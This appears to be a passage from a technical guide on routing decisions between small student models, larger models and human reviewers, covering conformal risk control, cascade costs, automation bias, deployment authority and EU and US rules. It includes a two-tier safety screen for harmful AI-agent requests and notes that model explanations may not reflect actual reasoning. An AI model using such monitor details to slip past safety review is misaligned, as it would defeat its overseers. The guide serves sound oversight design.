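When the two kinds of error have different costs, the two thresholds are no longer symmetrical. For hacked accounts, a false alarm costs $2 and a miss $100. If a review costs $1 and gives the right answer, it is the cheapest choice when the probability that the account was hacked is between 0.01 and 0.5. The desk should ignore the ticket below that range and raise the alert without a review above it.

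The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) cautions against using Chow's rule when the confidence scores are only estimates. A student model's probabilities are always estimates, so the desk should treat the calculated threshold as a starting point and check it on labelled tickets.

### Coverage and risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a model that may decline to answer with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Four points on the curve for 1,000 tickets might be:

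| Threshold | Coverage (%) | Errors among answered tickets | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 6 of 600 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 of 800 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 95 | 60 of 950 | 6.3 |
| None | 100 | 85 of 1,000 | 8.5 |

This student is a good candidate for a cascade, because escalating a fifth of the tickets removes three-quarters of its errors. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, the curve would be flat, with 8.5% of the answered tickets wrong at any threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a flat curve when Jev graded essays by language learners. Jev's confidence separated right grades from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance.

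### What conformal risk control promises

A threshold that looks safe on the desk's labelled tickets may do worse on new ones. Conformal risk control allows for this by choosing a slightly more cautious setting. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ for each case, where a larger λ means more caution. For hacked accounts, the loss could be 1 if a break-in gets neither an alert nor a review, and 0 otherwise. With *n* labelled break-ins, the method picks the smallest λ for which

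$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R_n$ is the average loss on those cases, *B* is the largest possible loss and α is the target. This is like adding one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome. The promise is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha$$

With 50 known break-ins and a target of 5%, the number of misses *k* must satisfy $(k+1)/51 \le 0.05$, so the method allows one miss, while the raw rate would allow two. A target of 1% requires at least 99 known break-ins. With fewer, the method uses its most cautious setting and escalates everything.

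The guarantee holds even if the student is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, because a poor student just escalates more cases. It requires the labelled cases and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new kind of phishing attack would break this assumption. The loss must also have an upper limit and never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, and the most cautious setting must meet the target. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds the condition that the model stays fixed, so the desk has to choose the threshold again after retraining, using cases left out of training.

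According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expectation is an average over both the labelled cases and the new one, so it doesn't guarantee that the desk's particular threshold misses at most 5%. With 300 break-ins, the method allows 14 misses, and about one in twenty thresholds chosen this way would miss more than 7% of new break-ins. The average also covers all break-ins, so the miss rate on Spanish tickets could be much higher.

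Selective risk, the error rate among answered tickets, doesn't meet the conditions, because more caution can raise it. If the student makes 5 errors in 100 answers, and a stricter threshold removes 20 answers that were all right, its error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the original guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly, and proves a weaker one. If the desk picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on *n* labelled cases, then

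$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{answered}) \ge 1-\alpha-\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

*K* measures how many places the threshold can move in the ranking of cases when one case is left out. With α = 0.05, 1,000 cases and an average *K* of 5, the guarantee drops from 95% to about 94%. *K* is usually small if the student's confidence tends to be lower on its wrong answers than on its correct ones.

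### *Trust or Escalate*

A guarantee is more useful when it covers the threshold actually in use. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides one for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The method starts from the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating an upper confidence bound on the judge's rate of disagreement with people. It stops before the bound exceeds α. If the labelled and new cases are independent draws from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge agrees with people on at least 1 − α of the cases it answers.

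Their cascade passes doubtful cases from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. To estimate confidence, they prompt each model up to five times with different examples of human preferences and average the results. On chatbot conversations, they set δ to 0.1 and aimed for 85% agreement. The cascade met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's answers when its confidence was at least 0.85 met it in 0.1% of splits. They also tried GPT-4 with a threshold that just met the target on the 500 labelled cases set aside for choosing it. This worked in 54.4% of splits, close to the roughly half that Li found with in-sample thresholds.

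The cascade gave a verdict on only 63.2% of the cases. GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of those verdicts, and the remaining 36.8% of cases would have needed a person. Because of the repeated prompts, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one prompt per model, the cost fell to 66% of GPT-4's, and the share of cases given a verdict fell to 60.9%. Lowering the target to 80% agreement cut the cost to 21.5% of GPT-4's and raised the share given a verdict to 77.6%.

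Later judge cascades have had mixed results. Roitman describes one that started with a Jev-style model and cut costs by 70% to 80% while losing less than 2% of accuracy. In another, the general decision model CLM had close to chance accuracy on some of the benchmarks, and the cascade escalated at least 92.3% of cases. Recalibrating CLM's confidence worked well but could not make its answers accurate enough to use without escalation.

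### Errors made with confidence

A cascade never escalates an error that the first model makes with high confidence. Li used two general models, Laya and Jev, without further training, and found that 26% of Laya's answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. When Laya kept all answers at that confidence level and passed the rest to Jev, it handled 41.7% of decisions locally, but accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 76.7% for Jev alone.

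The loss depends only on the cases that the first model keeps. If it keeps a share κ, and the two models are right on $a_1$ and $a_2$ of those cases, the accuracy of the cascade is

$$A_{\text{cascade}} = A_2 + \kappa\,(a_1-a_2)$$

where $A_2$ is the second model's accuracy on everything. A fall of 6 points with κ = 0.417 means that Jev would have been right 14 points more often than Laya on the cases Laya kept. The cascade saved about $16 per million decisions and added 60,000 errors, so it makes sense only if an error costs less than about 0.03 cents.

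Raising the threshold helps only if errors become rarer at higher confidence. The desk can check this by labelling a random sample of the tickets that the student would keep. It should continue doing so after launch, because tickets that the student gets wrong with high confidence are never escalated for review.

### When the fallback makes the same mistakes

Escalating an error doesn't help if the second model repeats it. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on nine sets of human judgements, such as grades for essays and chatbot replies. They examined Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets that used graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same three vendors did so in 94.8%. But human raters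 had disagreed on most of these items, so some of Jev's "errors" may be defensible.

A cascade would have kept these errors, but they show how little the models make up for each other's mistakes. With the inexpensive models as fallbacks, a cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose its threshold using the test data. Cascades were more useful for saving money, matching the best language model on seven of the nine sets for less than half the cost.

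Jev and the language models are not known to have learned from one another. A student has learned from its teacher, so the overlap in errors is likely to be worse when the desk escalates to that teacher. Suppose the student escalates 200 tickets and is wrong on 60. If the teacher erred on 8% of tickets regardless of the student's answer, it would correct about 55 of the 60 errors and introduce about 11 errors in the other 140 tickets, a net gain of 44. If the student learned 40 of its 60 errors from the teacher, the teacher could correct at most 20. With the same 11 new errors, the net gain would be at most 9.

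Soft labels add to the problem because they train the student to give low confidence where its teacher did, so the tickets it passes on are the ones that are hardest for the teacher too. In Wang's home-care test, the scheduler agreed with the student in most of the cases where student and teacher differed, so using the teacher's answer in all of them would have made the results worse.

The fallback needs something that the student and the original labels lacked, such as a model from another family, time to reason if the teacher labelled without reasoning, or access to the customer's order history. The desk can measure the benefit in advance by running the fallback on labelled tickets below the threshold and counting both the errors it corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong.

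### Counting the cost of both models

A cascade runs the first model on every case, including those it escalates. If $C_1$ is the cost of running the first model on all the traffic, $C_2$ is the same for the second, and *r* is the share of the second model's bill that remains, then

$$C = C_1 + r\,C_2$$

The cascade saves money only if $C_1$ is less than $(1-r)\,C_2$. Roitman's cost formula counts the first model's cost only for the cases that model keeps. This hardly matters when the second model costs a hundred times as much, but the formula can leave out most of the first model's cost when the escalation rate is high.

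In Li's two-tier safety review, the cost of running the small model cancels most of the saving. The small model, Jev, estimates the probability that a request to an AI agent is harmful. The software releases requests below a threshold and sends the rest to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for review. At a threshold of 0.1, it releases 34.4% of requests, but the review bill falls by only 23.9%, presumably because the released requests are shorter than average. Li first reported 23.9% as the saving. But running Jev on every request costs 19.6% of the original bill, which leaves a saving of 4.3%, or about $3 per million requests.

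| Release below | Sent to review (%) | Review cost | Cost with Jev | Harmful requests missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-screen | 100 | 100 | 100 | 11.6 |
| 0.05 | 75.2 | 85.1 | 104.7 | 11.6 |
| 0.1 | 65.6 | 76.1 | 95.7 | 11.6 |
| 0.2 | 58.9 | 68.2 | 87.8 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 53.3 | 61.3 | 80.9 | 15.1 |

The miss rates come from the same 540 requests used to compare the thresholds. When Li chose thresholds on half of the requests and tested them on the other half, the pre-screen added at least one miss in 47% of splits. The saving is small mainly because DeepSeek costs only $72 per million requests. If a person did the reviews, Jev's cost would be negligible.

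Speed is the more dependable benefit. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, the software releases 34% to 41% of requests in about 0.3 seconds. DeepSeek reviewed requests in batches of six, with a median of 4.1 seconds per batch and a 95th percentile of 33.8 seconds.

### The share of cases that can be skipped

Even a free and perfect first model can save only the share of traffic that doesn't need the second model. In Li's retrieval test, a search system finds a passage for a question, and a decision model checks whether the passage is relevant, so that the software can skip the language model if it isn't. Of the passages, 58% were irrelevant, so a perfect filter would avoid 58% of the calls. Jev avoided only about 20% when it was limited to losing at most 5% of the relevant passages.

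The mix of traffic also determines how many of the skipped calls are mistakes. Jev's figures imply that it rejected about 31% of the irrelevant passages. If only 20% of passages were irrelevant and its error rates stayed the same, it would skip 6.2% of calls correctly and 4.0% wrongly. The saving would halve to about 10%, and two in five skipped calls would be for questions that the language model could have answered. (Li reports that 97.9% of answerable questions still get through, but a 5% loss implies 95%. The higher figure matches the share of all questions that the filter doesn't wrongly stop.)

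Li recommends using a negative result to trigger another search instead of skipping the answer. The same limit applies to the support desk, where a student model can remove at most 30% of refund reviews if company policy requires a person to approve 70% of refunds.

### Letting the student reason briefly

Jeff, the family of open general decision models, has an optional step between a single pass and a call to another model. Geuter and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each type of question. If the decision model's confidence falls below the threshold, the original language model, with its LoRA matrices switched off, writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The decision model then processes the question again with this reasoning attached, and the software averages the log probabilities from the two passes and recalibrates the result.

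Using reasoning on 16.5% of the OpenDecisions questions raised the largest model's Capability score from 89.0 to 92.5, and using it on half raised the score to 94.1. In a separate speed test, the median time per question stayed near 0.05 seconds, but the mean rose from 0.06 to 0.74 seconds and the 90th percentile from 0.11 to 2.56. A question that triggers reasoning uses more than 200 tokens on average and takes roughly four to five seconds, so this method would not suit a system with a half-second deadline.

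A desk could copy the design if its student is a language model with separate LoRA matrices, but not if it is an encoder with a classification head, which can't write reasoning. The original model has not learned the desk's routing rules, so its prompt would have to include them. The step can help with overlooked details and short calculations, but it doesn't correct confident errors. It also wastes time on tickets that are ambiguous because the customer left out information, which reasoning can't recover.

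### Escalating to people

People can ask the customer a question or look up an order, so they can resolve cases that no model could settle from the email alone. But their time is limited. Suppose the desk receives 10,000 tickets a day and escalates 5% of them, or 500. If a review takes two minutes and each reviewer has six productive hours, one person can handle 180 a day and three can handle 540. If a product launch raises the escalation rate to 8%, the backlog grows by 260 tickets a day. After a working week, a newly escalated ticket waits more than two days.

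The desk therefore needs spare capacity for the days when the student's confidence is lowest. Lowering the threshold to shorten the queue would mean accepting more doubtful answers on those days. Sorting the queue by expected harm is better, because a case with a 10% chance of being a hacked account then comes before one that is equally likely to be a billing or a technical problem.

Reviewers may also defer to the student's suggested answer, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose the student is wrong on 30% of the 500 escalated tickets, and a careful reviewer is wrong on 5%. Careful review of every ticket leaves 25 errors. If reviewers instead accept the student's answer on half the tickets without reading them, about 88 errors remain. The risk grows when suggestions are usually right, because reviewers get little practice at rejecting them.

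The desk can measure how much reviewers defer to the student by hiding its answer on a random share of escalated tickets. If reviewers choose the student's answer for 70% of tickets when they can't see it and 90% when they can, seeing it is influencing them. Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the student's reduces this effect. It also helps keep the student's mistakes out of the labels used to train the next one.

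Finally, the software needs a rule for when nobody responds. Roitman's sample code keeps the first model's answer if its confidence is 0.85 or more, sends the case to a person if it is 0.30 or less, and sends anything in between to a larger model. The code has no time limit for the person's reply. If confidence means the top probability, a yes-or-no question never reaches a person, because its top probability can't be below 0.5.

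If the student's suggestion takes effect when the time runs out, cases will go through unreviewed whenever the team is overloaded. With 500 escalated tickets a day, a 30% error rate and a fifth of reviews expiring, that would mean 30 wrong answers daily. A safer default is the action that is easiest to reverse, such as holding a refund and telling the customer about the delay, or temporarily freezing an account that may have been hacked. These defaults can also harm customers, who may need the money or be locked out over a weekend, so someone has to be responsible for clearing the expired cases.

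## Deciding whether the model may act in a critical path

A support desk can tolerate a student model that sends one ticket in forty to the wrong team, but the same error rate would be alarming in a hospital's emergency department. A team can therefore decide separately for each action whether the model is good enough to act without a further check, based on the harm an error would do, the evidence on how often errors happen, and what people could still do to correct an error or limit its harm.

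### The inputs to the decision

Let $n_1$ be the number of cases a year that need an action, $u_1$ the highest miss rate that the tests leave open, $h_1$ the harm done by one miss, and $v_1$ the share of misses that someone catches and reverses in time. With the same quantities for false alarms, marked 0, the expected harm per year is at most

$$H = n_1 u_1 h_1 (1-v_1) + n_0 u_0 h_0 (1-v_0)$$

as long as live cases resemble the tested ones. If each bound *u* holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90%. A team that has never measured how many errors its staff reverse should set *v* to zero. The right comparison for *H* is the harm and cost of the current process, because people and larger models make mistakes too.

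*H* is an average, and a single fault can affect every case of a certain kind until somebody stops it. The team therefore also needs the worst loss it could suffer before then:

$$W = A \times d$$

where *A* is the most harm the student could do in a day within the limits set in code, and *d* is the number of days before someone notices and intervenes. A second check reduces these figures only as far as tests of the whole system can show, since two models often miss the same cases.

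The software also needs a default action for when the student is unsure or not running, and that default has to be able to handle the full volume of decisions. If *H* or *W* is too large, the team can still give the student narrower authority, such as letting it act in only one direction or below a set amount.

### Three cases

The figures here are invented, but they show how the inputs lead to different decisions.

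| | Ticket routing | Releasing a payment | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily volume | 10,000 tickets | 2,000 payments, 2 fraudulent | 200 patients, 10 needing immediate care |
| Costlier error | Wrong team, $4 | Fraud paid, $5,000 | Urgent patient waits and may die |
| Opposite error | Needless review, $1 | Genuine payment held, $10 | Needless recheck, 2 minutes |
| Reversible | Yes | Rarely | Often not |
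| Time to intervene | Hours | Until the bank sends the money | Minutes |
| Test result | 20 errors in 800 answers | No misses in 300 frauds | No misses in 300 urgent patients |
| Upper bound on the error rate | 3.6% | 1% | 1% |
| Second check | The receiving team | Limits in code | A nurse |
| Default | General queue | Hold the payment | The nurse's assessment |

**Ticket routing.** The student answers 8,000 tickets a day and passes 2,000 to people. At the upper bound, it misroutes 288 tickets, which cost $1,152, and the reviews cost $2,000. Having people route everything would cost $10,000. If a fault sent every ticket to sales, the sales team would notice within about an hour, after roughly 800 tickets and $3,200 of wasted work. The desk can let the student route tickets by itself. Reports of hacked accounts need their own test, because missing one costs far more than $4.

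**Releasing a payment.** On average, the student looks even better here. At the upper bound, it misses 0.02 frauds a day, which costs $100. Wrongly holding up to 3% of genuine payments would add about $600. Having people review all 2,000 payments at $10 each would cost $20,000.

The 1% bound applies to frauds like those in the test, but an attacker who finds an email that gets through can send it again. Ten such payments a day for 30 days would cost $1.5 million. So the company lets the student hold any payment, but release one only if it is $500 or less and goes to a bank account that the supplier has confirmed by phone. The company compares the released payments with delivery records the next morning, so ten successful frauds would cost at most $5,000 before someone noticed. If half of the payments are $500 or less, the company still avoids up to 1,000 reviews a day.

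**Emergency triage.** The hospital sees 3,650 patients a year who need immediate care, so a 1% bound allows up to 36 missed patients a year. To show that the student would miss fewer than one a year, the hospital would need to test it on about three years' worth of such patients without a miss. The same is true at any volume, because if *N* critical cases arrive each year, the rule-of-three bound 3/*n* falls to 1/*N* only when *n*, the number of critical cases tested, reaches 3*N*. There is much less evidence for the open decision models that did well on invented patient notes, since only about 100 of those notes described patients who needed immediate care.

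Nurses also miss urgent patients, perhaps more than 1% of them, so the student might do better than a nurse on average. The hospital can use both by letting the student raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. If the student flags 5% of the other 190 patients, rechecking those patients takes about 20 minutes of nursing time a day. A patient the student misses is then no worse off than before, provided nurses assess patients as carefully as they did without it. The hospital can check this by comparing the nurses' own miss rates before and after it introduces the student.

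### Narrow authority and emergency braking

The argument for limiting a system's authority comes from safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking. Engineers can provide strong assurance for this system because it has only one action and works within tight limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

Within those limits, engineers can calculate stopping distance from physics, so they don't have to test the brakes with every object that might lie on a road. A car at that speed that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs $v^2/2a \approx 80$ metres to stop, whether the obstacle is a lorry or a fallen tree.

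Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the brake's drawbacks. It can trigger needlessly, it brakes hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough, and it may cause a rear-end collision. They therefore suggest adding a layer between the main driving system and the brake. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the middle layer might detect an unidentified obstacle and change lanes early. This layer uses machine learning, so engineers can't assure it as strongly as the brake, but they only need to show that it reduces how often the brake has to activate.

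The payment case can use the same structure. The $500 limit and the list of confirmed accounts correspond to the brake, and the student is the middle layer that holds suspicious payments earlier. The company then needs evidence that the student reduces fraud and unnecessary reviews, and a few hundred cases can provide it. If the student fails, the limits in code cap the losses.

Triage is harder to arrange this way because it has no safe state. Stopping a car or holding a payment is usually safer than letting it proceed, but making a patient wait may endanger them, and putting them first takes a bed from someone else.

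The limits on operating conditions carry over least well to free text. A car can measure its own speed and a map can show whether it is on a highway, but no instrument measures whether an email is an ordinary billing question. Bloomfield and Rushby consider using a learned model to select a car's brake settings for a highway or a city, and think this task is simple enough for weaker assurance to suffice. Recognising every message that differs from a student model's training data is much harder.

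A team that uses a student on free text should therefore concentrate on limiting what the student can do. The team can also replace the free text with a form that has fields for an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a list, though customers may dislike the form and some problems won't fit it.

A model's hazards are also easier to list when it has a single purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developers of a general-purpose model can't list the hazards in advance because they don't know where others will use it. A desk that trains a student model for refunds can at least write down what a wrong refund would do. A company that uses a general decision model for the same job has to list the hazards itself, since the model's developer can't.

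### From shadow running to rollback

A student that passes its tests should first run in shadow mode, judging live tickets while people or the old system continue to make the decisions. Broken connections, missing fields and unfamiliar kinds of ticket usually show up on the first day. Errors on rare cases can't show up until those cases arrive. Collecting 300 critical cases takes three days if 100 customers a day report hacked accounts, a month for the hospital's urgent patients, and five months for payment fraud. Shadow running can't show how people will respond to the student's decisions, such as whether customers reword refused requests until one succeeds.

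Those effects appear in a limited release, in which the student acts on perhaps 5% of the tickets it can answer, selected by choosing customers at random. At 400 decisions a day, a misrouting rate of 2.5% means about ten errors a day. The team would notice a doubling of that rate in a day or two, because the receiving teams pass tickets on quickly. A wrongly refused refund may go unnoticed until the customer disputes it weeks later. The team should therefore wait at least as long as serious complaints normally take to arrive before giving the student more traffic.

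After full release, random audits are the main way to find errors that the student makes with high confidence. If people audit *a* decisions a day and a certain error affects a share ε of them, the average wait until an audit finds the first one is

$$\frac{1}{a\,\varepsilon}\ \text{days}$$

and with 95% probability an audit finds one within about three times as long. With 50 audits a day and an error in 0.5% of decisions, the average wait is four days, and the longer figure is 12. By then a student that decides 8,000 tickets a day has made 480 such errors. For an error in 1 of 10,000 decisions, the figures are 200 and 600 days. Audits are therefore too slow to prevent the rarest losses, and limits in code have to contain them.

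Drift alarms are faster but less specific. Software can track the share of tickets sent to each team, the share escalated, and the length and language of messages. If the student normally flags 100 hacked accounts a day, chance alone moves the count by about 10 (the square root of 100), so a rise to 130 stands out on the same day. The alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the student is wrong. It also misses changes that leave the tickets looking the same, such as a new refund policy.

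All of these measurements apply only while the model stays the same. The team should store the weights, prompt, calibration, thresholds and serving software together as one version, since a change to any of them can change decisions. A provider can replace a hosted model without changing its name, which may have happened to the teacher in Wang's home-care test. The team can detect this within a day by sending the same 200 stored tickets every morning and comparing the probabilities, which costs less than a cent for short tickets at Jev's price.

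The team needs no alarm to detect a policy change because the company knows the date in advance. From that date, people or explicit rules should handle the affected tickets until a retrained student has passed its tests. If nobody tells the team, the audits will reveal the change after some days, but only if the auditors know the new policy.

A new version of the teacher is less urgent because it doesn't change a student already trained on the old one. It matters when the team collects more labels, since the two versions may answer differently. The team should compare them on human-labelled tickets before mixing their answers in one training set. Any retrained student should go through shadow running again.

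Rollback, or returning to the previous version, takes minutes if the team keeps that version ready. But it can start only after something else has detected the problem, and it can't undo earlier decisions. In the example with a 12-day delay, the team would have to search 96,000 logged decisions for similar mistakes. The previous version also won't help if the policy has changed since the team trained it. People may not be able to take over either. At 180 tickets per reviewer per day, handling 10,000 tickets within a day would take 56 reviewers. A larger model is a more realistic fallback for routing, if the desk regularly rehearses the switch.

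### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The main judgment on its scope is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the CJEU, the EU's highest court. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

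The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would not know enough to explain it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, stresses that the ruling depended on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

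A probability from a student model is much like such a score. A company can't safely assume that calling the output a recommendation keeps it outside Article 22, especially if staff nearly always follow it. The judgment concerned two separate organisations, so it doesn't settle cases where one company both runs the model and employs the reviewers. Even so, the company should record how often reviewers overrule the model, because that would be important evidence.

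Where Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision, even if the person never objects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

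Routing a ticket will rarely affect anyone enough for the rule to apply. The rule usually doesn't cover payments between companies either, but it might cover blocking a person's only source of income. Fully automated triage uses health data, so it would face a stricter test, requiring either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, but an early compromise draft among the member states dropped this change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current Article 22 applies until those talks produce a new law.

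The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The duties include risk management, suitable training data, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, partly because companies needed technical standards to work from. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, which can include medical devices. A hospital that starts building a triage student now should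 plan for these duties, since it may still be using the student when they take effect.

### US guidance for banks

American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, ties the amount of checking to a model's materiality, meaning how much of the business depends on it and what it is for. Under it, banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that rents a model should still validate it and compare its outputs with real outcomes, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

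The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable in itself, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI, but its principles apply to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". It therefore seems to cover a student that only returns probabilities, but not a teacher that writes out its decisions. Whether it covers a student inside an agent that moves money is less clear.

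The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November that covers generative and agentic systems. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. Under the framework, controls can become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology is. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework also covers reversibility, tested ways to suspend a system, and monitoring for rare but harmful events. The framework doesn't create new requirements for banks, but Tolomia (2026) reported in July, in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, that examiners already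 ask about vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations.

### Whether a small model is safer than a large one

People who favour a small student for critical decisions argue that a team can measure it thoroughly. Its answers come from a fixed list, it gives nearly the same probability whenever it sees the same input, and running 30,000 test cases costs very little. There is also some evidence that training for decisions improves calibration. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tested general decision models on HANS, the misleading sentence pairs. Those with at least 4 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.030 to 0.087, compared with 0.144 for Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model, when the software read its option probabilities directly. Gemma4-8B's error was higher still when it wrote the probabilities as text. None of these models was a student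 trained for one task, so a desk would have to measure its own student's calibration.

Consistency depends partly on who controls the model. A large open-weight model on the company's own servers can be as fixed as a student, while a provider can change a hosted decision model overnight. Consistency also doesn't always make errors less harmful. Suppose a large model's errors are random and it approves a fraudulent email 1% of the time. An attacker who sends the email 100 times has a $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of getting at least one approval. A consistent student would do better by refusing the same email every time. But if the attacker finds wording that the student accepts, that wording will work every time until someone intervenes. Once an audit finds such an error, though, the team can reproduce, study and block it.

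The opposing argument is that distillation removes safeguards that a large model has. The large model may detect a strange request in an invoice even if no one anticipated that kind of fraud, and it can produce an explanation of its decision for a reviewer. The first advantage is plausible, given how badly the fine-tuned judges in Huang and colleagues' study did on unfamiliar formats. A team can measure that advantage for a particular decision by leaving one product or type of fraud out of the student's training, then testing both models on it.

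The value of written reasoning is more disputed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* cites several studies in which models' explanations sounded convincing but did not reflect how the models reached their answers. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat an explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer. The explanation can still be useful because, unlike a bare probability of 0.97, it contains claims that the reviewer can check. If the model writes that the supplier confirmed a new bank account by phone and there is no record of a call, the reviewer has a reason to stop the payment.

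With a decision model, software can instead remove words from the input and measure how the probability changes. The simplest version removes one word at a time, which fails when either of two signs is enough to produce the same answer. If a patient has both chest pressure and dangerously low blood pressure, removing either one leaves the answer at "immediate", so neither appears to matter. KernelSHAP, a more thorough method, removes many combinations of words. In the study, 512 combinations took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per input. Running that many with a model that writes its answers would take far too long.

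The study also tested the method on rules planted in the prompt, including some that either of two words could trigger. KernelSHAP recovered 57.1% to 82.1% of the links between such words when it used probabilities, and 89.3% to 100% with log-odds. Log-odds work better because a probability already close to 1 can hardly rise when the second word is also present, while its log-odds can. The method shows a reviewer which words influenced the student, but not whether they were good reasons for the decision.

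For payments, the case for a student model whose performance can be measured is stronger than the case for a large model, because limits in code can contain the fraud the student misses. Triage has no comparable limit, and an unusual patient may be the one who most needs attention, so the student's loss of general competence matters more. Neither model has enough evidence behind it to replace the triage nurse.
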